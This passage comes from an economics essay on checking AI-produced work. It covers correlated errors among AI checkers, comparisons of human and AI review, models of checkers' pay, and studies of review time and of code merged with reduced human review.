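Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contracts are wrong, and an AI check catches and fixes 80% of them, leaving 200 faulty contracts, or 2%. A second check that also catches 80%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, would leave 40, or 0.4%. But if the second check misses all the same errors as the first, 2% remain wrong.

Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both miss a share m of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

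share of errors that both miss = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

The second check therefore catches a share d(1 − ρ) of the errors the first one missed, where d = 1 − m. With d = 0.8 and a correlation ρ of 0.25, it catches 60% of those errors, compared with 80% if the correlation were zero.

That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models whether thousands of statements were true and compared their answers in pairs. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that the correlation between two models' errors on false statements averaged 0.25. In three of the harder sets, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. In a set of simple facts, less than 3% were.

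Even without knowing the right answers, a checker can find some errors that AI models share. For example, it can ask two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both say only that sixty-one is larger, a checker that doesn't know the answer can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

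Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the same activity it rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models matters more. Two checkers that each catch 90% of errors leave 0.64% of the contracts wrong even with a correlation of 0.6, while two that each catch 80% leave 0.8% wrong with a correlation of only 0.25.

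Better models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they were more accurate overall.

### Many checkers, few opinions

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The nine models amounted to 2.2 independent opinions, by the same formula that gave 1.8 for the fifteen website practitioners. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

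The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes hardly helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

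In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A lawyer who could always tell which model to believe would therefore have an error rate of 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best model.

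This suggests that firms could pay people to settle disagreements between models. But people would then never see the errors on which the models agree. When Gorbett and colleagues measured models' internal activity, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

A firm also can't work out what gets past a whole panel by comparing its members in pairs. For example, three checkers might each miss two of four equally common kinds of error. If they miss kinds 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, nobody catches kind 1, and a quarter of all errors get through. If they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, no error gets past all three. In both cases, any two checkers miss exactly one kind of error in common, so comparing pairs can't distinguish the two panels.

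Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Neither voting among the models nor picking the best one for each problem could therefore score above 94.8%. The 5.2% is just 17 problems, and some may have had faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few confident errors that GPT and Claude models shared, and lists flawed questions among the possible reasons.

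### What would a person catch?

People seem likely to have different blind spots from machines, and some evidence supports this. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people correctly answered 76% of mathematical and algorithmic questions and 84% of questions about images, while models correctly answered 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, those harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. However, the people and the models answered different sets of questions, and the people's questions were written to make models fail.

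When people and models answer the same questions, their errors look more alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested everyday reasoning and found that changing a single word could make a problem easier or harder for both people and models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted mistakes on 56 puzzles into types and found that the mix of types was similar for models and people. Two solvers can make the same types of mistake on different puzzles, so the similar mix is weaker evidence that a person would overlook a particular error by a model.

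Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence task, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Kohli also treats people as interchangeable strangers, whereas colleagues who trained together may think alike.

People and models sometimes share a mistaken theory. On Dooskin's website tests, panels of two different AI models agreed with each other far more than with the real results (a kappa of 0.74, against about 0.2), and 16 votes from one model were equivalent to about two independent votes. Dooskin suggests that the models learned the same folk wisdom about web design that practitioners believe. A practitioner added to such a panel would share the models' beliefs.

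All of these studies compare how people and models answer questions or make predictions. The breast screening experiment by Taib and colleagues comes closer to measuring a human second check. Readers caught 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without the AI's marks, and 39% when they worked with them. The table applies these rates to the 200 faulty contracts left after the AI check. The human figures are only illustrative because the rates come from ten readers and 14 cancers.

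| Second check | Share of the 200 errors caught | Faulty contracts left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same blind spots as the first | 0% | 200 |
| Person who sees the AI's verdict | 39% | 122 |
| AI, with the correlation from Kohli | 49% | 102 |
| AI, with the correlation from Gorbett and colleagues | 60% | 80 |
| Person who works without the AI's verdict | 71% | 58 |
| Fully independent, catching 80% | 80% | 40 |

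On these figures, a person who reviews the work without seeing the AI's verdict does better than a second AI check, but one who sees the verdict first does worse. The AI check also costs far less. At the earlier costs of $30 for a human check and $200 for each good draft spoiled, even a person who caught all 200 errors would be worth paying only if each error cost about $2,000 or more. That threshold rises to about $2,800 if the person catches 71% of the errors, and to about $5,100 at 39%. If the firm first runs two AI checks, which leave 1% of contracts wrong, a person who still caught 71% of the remaining errors would be worth paying only if each error cost more than about $5,600.

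### False confidence or enough variety?

Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. In their model, the cost of a check is the lower of a human expert's fee and the cost of an AI check, which falls as computing power grows. More and more work therefore passes some kind of check, and the share that appears verified does not fall. But if the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI that did the work, the work can drift away from what people want without anyone noticing.

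The studies of shared errors support part of this. A firm that treats Kohli's judges as independent would expect 40 faulty contracts to remain after two checks, but about 102 would. Its estimate becomes proportionally less accurate with each check it adds. Five independent checks that each catch 80% would leave less than one faulty contract in 10,000, but if 5% of the original errors are undetectable by any AI checker, at least 50 will remain.

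However, a check that shares many errors with the producer can still be worth running. In the table, a second AI check removes about half of the errors that the first one left. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors greatly increase the drift, but do not estimate by how much. The danger they describe comes mainly from counting correlated checks as independent, which a firm can avoid by planting errors and measuring how many get past the whole system.

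The case for AI checking is strongest when the checks are of different kinds. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model when quality was similar, and attributed the gains to the models failing on different questions. Running a program or comparing a quotation with its source should be a more independent check than another model's judgment, because the result depends on something outside any model's training. Running a program can still miss an error if one model misreads the instructions and then writes both the program and its tests based on that misreading.

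Catalini and colleagues could accept all this and still maintain that verification belongs to people, because their model defines human verification as whatever checking can't be measured. Once a check becomes measurable, for example when a programmer turns it into an automatic test, it counts as execution, the ordinary work that AI can take over. No example of successful AI checking can refute their claim, so the useful question is how much work remains for people. Once software can reliably test whether a liability cap covers late delivery, a firm no longer needs a lawyer to check that. It may still need her to find out whether the client can accept the cap, but that is part of deciding what is wanted rather than evaluating the draft.

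## What does economic theory predict for the pay of people who check?

If AI checkers miss some errors that people can find, the work of finding them could pay well or badly. Economists have no agreed theory of checkers' pay, but several recent models are relevant. They differ mainly in what they assume AI can replace.

### A model with checking as the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues give checking the largest role. They line up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate and number them from 0 to 1. In the simple version of their model, automating task i costs

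c_A = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. Checking the result costs

c_H = w · t_fb / S

Catalini and colleagues model the cost of a check as w × t_fb / S, where w is the checker's wage, t_fb is the feedback latency and S is the checker's experience. They reason that someone who approves a ten-year lease charges for more than the time spent reading it, because they are answerable for as long as a mistake could surface. Experience shortens the effective wait because an expert can foresee how a deal is likely to turn out. With a wage of $100 an hour, a latency of 10 hours and an experience of 5, a check costs $200.

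A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage, and can afford to check it when c_H is below B, the most it would pay for a check. These two conditions create four zones, shown here with illustrative examples:

| | Check is affordable | Check is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: copying fields from a fund document | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year business strategy |
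| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: winning over a difficult client |

Suppose people can affordably check 40% of tasks. If growth in K raised the share of tasks that firms automate from 30% to 90%, at least half of all tasks would be automated without being affordable to check, which would put them in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect income to go to whoever can supply the missing checks.

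High pay for experts reduces demand for their checks, which partly limits how much they can earn. Suppose one checker takes two hours at $100 an hour, and an expert with twice the experience takes one hour at $300. The expert's check costs $300 instead of $200, so a firm with a budget of $250 will not hire her. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". They expect firms to hire experts where errors cost the firm a lot, as in healthcare and finance, and to check only samples or nothing elsewhere.

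Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of the cost curves in their model rather than measuring them. They also take the wage and the budget as given instead of deriving them from supply and demand, so the model can show when checking is scarce but not what checkers would end up earning.

### Does checking time have to stay scarce?

The model's prediction of scarcity rests partly on the strict assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to the economy's productive capacity, even when the AI does exactly what people want. But in the earlier example, where one draft in fifty is wrong and each error causes a loss of $1,000, an unchecked draft carries an average loss of $20. A client who values a good draft at $300 would still use it. A shortage of checkers holds back output only where the expected loss is large compared with the value of the work.

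The amount of checking that people can do may also grow. The model has a fixed supply of human time, but people who lose routine work can move into checking. Suppose people spend 10 of every 100 working hours on checking, AI takes over the other 90, and half of those 90 hours move into checking. Hours of checking then rise from 10 to 55. Catalini and colleagues measure checking capacity as hours multiplied by experience, so if the newcomers have a fifth of the experience of existing checkers, capacity nearly doubles, from 10 to 19. The loss of junior training could later reduce it.

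Better tools also let each checker do more. If machine output doubles every year and checks per hour grow by 50%, after five years there will be 4.2 times as much output per unit of checking capacity as there is now. If checks per hour also double every year, the shortage doesn't get worse. Catalini and colleagues accept that tools can do this and recommend investing in them, but don't expect it to happen without deliberate effort.

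They also describe a "codifier's curse" that makes experts less scarce. When an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data and reduce the need for her next time. Refusing to share what she knows gains her little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge. Human checkers are therefore most likely to stay scarce where errors are expensive, feedback is slow and each case is different.

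### More machine work can raise a checker's pay

Where checking is scarce, Catalini and colleagues treat it as a complement to machine work, so more of one raises the value of the other. A simple version of their formula is

effective labour = √(M × H)

where M is the amount of machine work and H is the hours of human checking. One more hour of checking adds ½√(M/H). With 100 units of each, effective labour is 100 and an extra hour adds 0.5. With four times the machine work, effective labour is 200 and an extra hour adds 1. If competition sets pay equal to what an extra hour adds, the hourly wage doubles.

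Checkers receive half of the income in both cases, but only because the formula uses a square root. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and in this formula it is 1. The table shows the effect of quadrupling machine work at other elasticities, starting from the same point.

| Elasticity of substitution | Hourly pay of checkers | Checkers' share of income |
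|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 2.56 times | Rises from 50% to 80% |
| 1 | Doubles | Stays at 50% |
| 2 | Rises 1.5 times | Falls from 50% to 33% |

These are gains in output, but pay also depends on the output's price. Suppose all the extra machine work goes into supply contracts, and doubling the number of contracts halves their price. Each hour of checking then contributes to twice as many contracts at half the price, so the checker's pay doesn't change.

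### AI checks put a ceiling on it

Now suppose AI can replace human checking one for one. Effective labour becomes √(M × (H + V)), where V is the amount of AI checking, measured in the human hours it replaces. Let each unit of effective labour be worth $100, and let an AI check that replaces an hour of human work cost $40. No firm will pay a person more than $40 an hour, because it can buy the same check from a machine. With 100 hours of human checking available, the results are:

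| Machine work | Wage without AI checks | Wage with AI checks | Human checkers' share of income with AI checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $40 | 32% |
| 400 | $100 | $40 | 8% |
| 1,600 | $200 | $40 | 2% |

More machine work no longer raises the wage for human checking, because firms meet the extra demand with AI checks. If the price of an AI check halves from $40 to $20, so does the wage. Correlated errors raise this ceiling on the wage but don't remove it. If an AI check is worth only 60% of an hour of human checking, the ceiling at the original $40 price rises to about $67.

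Catalini and colleagues include such a ceiling in their own model. If an AI check costs ξ/K, where ξ is the amount of computation it needs, a firm hires a person only if

w < ξ · S / (K · t_fb)

The wage ceiling is higher for experienced checkers, but it falls towards zero as computing power grows. It is also lowest where feedback is slowest, because in this formula delay raises the cost of a human check but not of an AI check. Wages depend on which checks firms buy, even if AI checks give those firms false confidence.

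In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Restrepo proves that, under these assumptions, computers will eventually do all bottleneck work, which is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. People may do some of it alongside them, and will earn the value of the computing power they save. Firms may leave some of the remaining work, called supplementary, entirely to people, but only if it pays less than the computing power needed to automate it would cost. In this model, then, whichever kind of work checking is, it can't pay more than the value of the computing power needed to do it.

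The ceiling on wages need not be low. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power settles at a positive level, because a computer that checks contracts can't do something else at the same time. Wages end up higher on average than before AI could do everything. But they stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would add at most 10^28.

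Wages could take a long and uneven path to that point. In simulations from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, but wages collapse as the economy nears full automation. They can recover if AI leaves some work to people and enough capital accumulates to make labour scarce again. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that even an economy that eventually automates everything does so slowly in the long run. People might therefore keep some tasks for a long time, but in this model long-run wages stagnate despite explosive growth.

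### Which judgment gains from better predictions?

The best-known argument for optimism is older than these models and concerns judgment in general. An early version appeared in Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016). When machines lower the cost of prediction, human skill at prediction loses value, but people can base more decisions on predictions, and each decision needs judgment.

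In a later model, this is true of only some judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, consider a choice between a safe action and a risky one. For example, a company can keep its present supplier, which is worth $100,000, or switch to a new one, which is equally likely to be reliable and worth $150,000 or unreliable and worth nothing. Without more information, the company keeps its present supplier. The new deal may also have a hidden feature that makes a reliable supplier worth $80,000 more or $80,000 less, and a perceptive employee might notice it.

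| What the employee notices | Value without a prediction | Value with a perfect prediction of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden opportunity | $15,000 | $0 |
| A hidden cost | $0 | $15,000 |

Without a prediction of whether the new supplier is reliable, the company stays with its current supplier by default. An employee who spots a hidden opportunity persuades it to take the risk of switching, but spotting a hidden cost changes nothing. With a perfect prediction, the company switches whenever the new supplier is reliable, so the employee is useful only when she spots a hidden cost that makes switching a mistake. Better prediction therefore raises the value of spotting hidden costs and lowers the value of spotting hidden opportunities.

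Spotting a hidden cost is much like checking, since it stops a firm from acting on a recommendation that looks good. This supports higher pay for checkers, but only if the machine can't spot the cost too. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that people judge less well when they monitor more decisions, so judgment can become more valuable without people using it more often. The best strategy is then to concentrate on the decisions with the most at stake and leave the rest to the machine, even where a person would have improved the result.

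Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend the argument to tools that help people do the work. In their model, a worker keeps improving a product until she can't think of another improvement. If she finds a further one with probability γ each time, and each is worth M after costs, their expected total value is γM/(1 − γ). If a tool raises M from $10 to $20, that total rises by $10 for a worker with γ = 0.5 and by $40 for one with γ = 0.8.

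Agrawal and colleagues prove that skill at finding improvements always becomes more valuable with better tools. But this skill is about deciding what to do next, not whether finished work is good enough. Knowing which action to take once the facts are known gains value only if the tool doesn't reduce people's effort too much. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools can make full automation less likely, because a firm must specify its judgments in advance to automate fully. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents are learning to make such judgments themselves, which would leave people to verify the work.

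### One weak task can spoil the whole

The way tasks within a job depend on each other is another reason for optimism. Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of a recipe's steps in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that the tasks' qualities multiply and that workers can spend the time a machine saves them on their remaining tasks.

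Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation. Suppose a deal requires drafting and negotiating, and its value is the product of the quality of each. A person who spends h hours of an eight-hour day on either task achieves a quality of h/8, so splitting the day equally gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine drafts at a quality of 0.6, the person can negotiate all day, and the deal's value rises to 0.6. A machine that drafts at 0.9 raises it to 0.9, which makes the negotiator's work 50% more valuable. But if another machine can negotiate at 0.95, the firm can get 0.855 without her, and she adds only 0.045.

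Checking differs from negotiating because it corrects the machine's work instead of adding a separate part. When the error rate in the earlier example fell from one draft in ten to one in fifty, the loss that a check prevented fell by four-fifths. The same improvement would make the negotiator about 9% more valuable. As machines improve, correcting their work therefore becomes less valuable, while the tasks they can't do become more valuable.

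A larger volume of work can offset a lower error rate. If machines produce four times as many drafts with a fifth of the error rate, the total number of errors falls by 20%. If they produce ten times as many at that rate, the total doubles. Catalini and colleagues are optimistic about checking because of growth in the quantity of machine work, but improvements in its quality have the opposite effect.

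Automation may also stay partial for some time. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that near-perfect accuracy costs far more than good accuracy, so firms often save most by automating part of a task and keeping people for the rest. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for tasks exposed to computer vision, mostly through partial automation. But when one supplier spreads its costs over many firms, automation becomes worthwhile for many more tasks, and the systems firms adopt typically perform most of a task.

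### One check for a whole chain

AI can also reduce the number of checks by doing several steps in a row before a person checks its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also link several AI steps into a chain, so that a person checks only the final result. For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report.

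If checking the last step takes time t, and AI completes the steps correctly with probabilities q₁ to q_n, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n)

because the person sends the work back until the whole chain succeeds. In one of their examples, three steps take 25, 6 and 8 hours by hand, if we treat their units of time as hours. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the last one takes 4 hours. The final row of the table extends the example to an AI that never fails.

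| Arrangement | Hours of manual work | Hours of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest method for each step on its own | 31 | 4.4 | 35.4 |
| One chain | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| One chain with an AI that never fails | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, chaining more than triples the hours people spend checking but cuts total human work by more than half. Further improvements in AI then reduce the hours of checking too.

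Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check always reveals whether the chain has succeeded, but few of the experiments on human checkers support this. They also assume that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking a single step, though they note that their argument would still hold if each step added a little checking time. If reviewers miss errors from earlier steps, chains save less than the model predicts, and firms may want checks in the middle.

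Pay in this model depends on skill, so people who check can earn more or less than people who do the work by hand. When firms can redesign jobs, each wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. Suppose each manual step in the example adds $20 to the hourly wage and the final check adds $15. Someone who does two steps by hand and checks the third earns $55 an hour, while someone who checks the chain earns $15, despite spending over three times as long on checking. But if the final check required a rarer skill that added $70, checking the chain would pay more than the $60 an hour for doing all three steps by hand.

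Most real chains are still short. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in each occupation with records of how people use Claude. When a language model put the tasks in order, those performed by AI came in runs of 1.45 tasks on average. In business processes that practitioners had ordered, the average was 1.16. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, and Demirer and colleagues expect chains to lengthen as AI becomes more reliable.

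In David Autor and Neil Thompson's 2025 theory of expertise, as summarised by Li and colleagues, pay also depends on the skill the remaining work requires. When automation removes the less expert parts of a job, what remains requires more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people are employed. If AI takes over a lawyer's routine drafting and leaves her to assess unusual liability clauses, for example, checking should pay more than her old job. When automation removes the expert parts, wages fall but more people are employed. Checking should therefore pay less if AI does the difficult drafting and leaves someone to compare names and dates.

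### Pay per hour, hours and share of income

A rise in the hourly wage says little about how checkers do as a group. Suppose a company employs 100 checkers, and better tools then let it manage with 30 of the most skilled, at twice the pay:

| Illustrative figures, per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $50 | $100 |
| Hours of checking | 16,000 | 4,800 |
| Total pay of checkers | $800,000 | $480,000 |
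| Company's revenue | $2 million | $4 million |
| Checkers' share of revenue | 40% | 12% |

Seventy people have lost this work and the group earns 40% less, even though the rise in hourly pay makes checking look more valuable. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* includes a similar case, in which an ever smaller share of "superstar" workers earn ever higher wages while most labour loses its value.

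Some of the income from checking may not go to checkers. Catalini and colleagues expect clients to pay for insured results and the best experts to gather in a few firms with enough capital to cover losses. A client who pays $500 for a guaranteed contract is buying both the check and a promise of payment if something goes wrong. The investors whose capital backs that promise will want a return, so the price of verified work can rise much faster than the wages of the people who verify it.

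### Where the models disagree

| Model | Main assumption | Prediction for checkers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Machine work needs scarce human checking to be productive | Rises for experienced checkers as machine work grows |
| Agrawal and colleagues | People notice things that the machine's prediction leaves out | Rises for judgment about hidden costs, falls for judgment about hidden opportunities |
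| Gans and Goldfarb | The qualities of tasks multiply | Can rise while automation is partial |
| Demirer and colleagues | One reliable check covers a whole chain | Depends on the skill the last check requires |
| Autor and Thompson | Pay depends on how expert the remaining tasks are | Rises if checking is more expert than the work AI took over |
| Restrepo | Enough computing power can replace any human work | Stays positive but cannot exceed the cost of the computing power it saves |

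In the long run, the pay of people who check depends most on the price of an AI check that is as good as an hour of human checking. In the example where that price is $40, each dollar off the price lowers the human wage by a dollar. According to Restrepo, every kind of work has such a price, but Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checks can be trusted with the work where human checking matters most.

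The models also differ on how much human checking a given amount of machine work requires. A firm that switches from checking every step to checking once every five steps needs a fifth as many checks, leaving aside failed attempts. Machine work would then have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of checkers busy. Whether they stay busy depends on how much more work clients buy as it gets cheaper, and on whether clients still want a check when errors become rare.

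Finally, pay depends on how many people can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues assume that checking takes long experience, whereas in Demirer and colleagues' model it may take less skill than doing the work. If people can learn to check contracts in one year but need ten to learn to write them, competition from newcomers will hold down the pay for checking.

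## How much human checking remains when AI does the task?

Even when an AI system finishes a job in minutes, a person may still need hours to inspect the result and redo it if it fails. Researchers have estimated how much human time remains on sample tasks from dozens of occupations. In daily work, some software companies now accept AI-written code that no person has read.

### Inspecting the work and redoing it

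GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, includes work such as a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. Graders from the same occupation compared AI systems' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, then calculated how long a task would take if an expert let the AI try once, inspected the result, and did the whole task by hand if the result wasn't good enough:

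expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H

M is the AI's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, and H is the time an expert needs to do the task. R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404. The researchers measured w, the share of tasks on which the AI's work is good enough, by how often graders preferred the AI's work to the expert's.

GPT-5, a model from 2025, finished tasks in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the experts. But w was only 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. An expert who tried GPT-5 first would therefore be just 1.12 times faster than one working without AI. An expert who kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough would be 1.39 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, for which w was 12.5%, trying the AI first would have slowed the expert down.

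Trying the AI first saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% at GPT-5's speed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. At that rate, AI saves a client time only if inspecting a project takes less than a fortieth of the time needed to do it. Agents have improved greatly since then.

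Scores on GDPval have also risen. In a 2026 update to *GDPval*, the best model's work matched or beat the expert's on about 74% of tasks. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The table applies the formula to several values of w, leaving out the few minutes the AI takes.

| Share of AI work that is good enough | Minutes of review | Minutes of redoing | Total human minutes | Review as a share of human time |
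|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 109 | 354 | 463 | 24% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 109 | 246 | 355 | 31% |
| 74% (best model in the 2026 update, counting ties) | 109 | 105 | 214 | 51% |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 109 | 0 | 109 | 100% |

As AI improves, checking grows from a quarter of the human work on each task to all of it, while the total human work per task falls by three-quarters. Experts who now only review would need clients to order 3.7 times as many tasks to stay as busy as they were before AI.

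These totals assume that an expert inspects every result and always recognises inadequate work. Yet two expert graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and in Merali's trial people handed in worse work than the best models produced alone. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that their calculation leaves out the review that human work normally gets and the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Whether an expert should inspect everything depends on how much a mistake costs. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Most of the rest was usable. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, roughly 1.8% of all its work would have been catastrophic. A review cost $86 on average. If reviews served only to prevent catastrophes and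 caught every one, they would be worth paying for when a catastrophe costs more than about $4,700. If the best model in the 2026 update failed on 26% of tasks, with the same share of catastrophes among its failures, that threshold would rise to about $11,000.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded times for experts who used AI on the 220 public GDPval tasks with the times of experts who worked without it. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, including the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That makes them about 1.3 times as fast, close to what the formula gives for GPT-5.

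The experts with AI also did better work than unaided experts. GLM 5.2, an open model, matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work. The improvement could come from the experts' corrections or from the AI they used. Another AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. When GLM 5.2 matched an assisted expert's work, it needed about 84% less time. An employer who could predict which tasks those were would have little reason to pay for an expert's time on them.

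### Code that passes its tests

Software might need little human review because programmers can test code automatically. Developers propose changes as pull requests, which someone normally reviews before merging them into the shared code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Most had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

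METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not meet the project's standards, which tests seldom measure.

METR made that allowance by also giving the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. In the formula for the value of a check, f, the share of good work a reviewer wrongly changes, could then be as high as 0.32, far above the 0.05 in the earlier example. The true figure is probably lower, because the maintainers were working on old code without their usual testing tools, and asking for a revision does not always make a change worse. Still, the 68% acceptance rate suggests that some AI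 changes fail review because reviewers disagree about what is good enough.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents had only one attempt, while human developers can respond to feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Developers could also write down some of a project's standards for an AI reviewer to apply, which would leave people less to check.

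### Does AI save developers time?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Lijo reanalysed the data and found that developers spent 5.2 minutes more fixing their work after review when AI was allowed, but the true difference could be zero (confidence interval −0.6 to 12.1 minutes).

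In a second trial, which began in August 2025, developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results could be due to chance. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

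These trials measure how long a developer takes to make a change, but AI can also add work for the reviewer. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a vendor that tracks software development. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. The data do not show how much of this AI caused, but a company that counts only the hours of the developer making the change could overestimate its savings.

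### Letting code through unread

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a system that the company uses to review code written with Claude. Several AI agents look for bugs in a pull request, try to rule out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The company said that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, which made review a bottleneck. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system.

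That increase suggests that human reviewers had been skimming, though a substantive comment may not identify a serious bug. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, but that rate doesn't measure how many bugs it missed. A review cost $15 to $25 on average, the same as 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Anthropic left the approval of changes to people.

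By October, the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, no longer required a human reviewer for every change. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's own code. A typical change now goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change before anyone opens a pull request.
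2. Automated tests run again, and separate AI reviews look for bugs and security flaws. Any unresolved finding blocks the change.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. After a final round of tests, Anthropic's employees try the new version before customers get it.
5. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems and can switch a feature off or undo the change.

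The team wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who may be the author. It therefore counts human approvals and comments and measures how long changes wait for a person. It treats a rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that someone later undoes) as a sign that it has cut review too far. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

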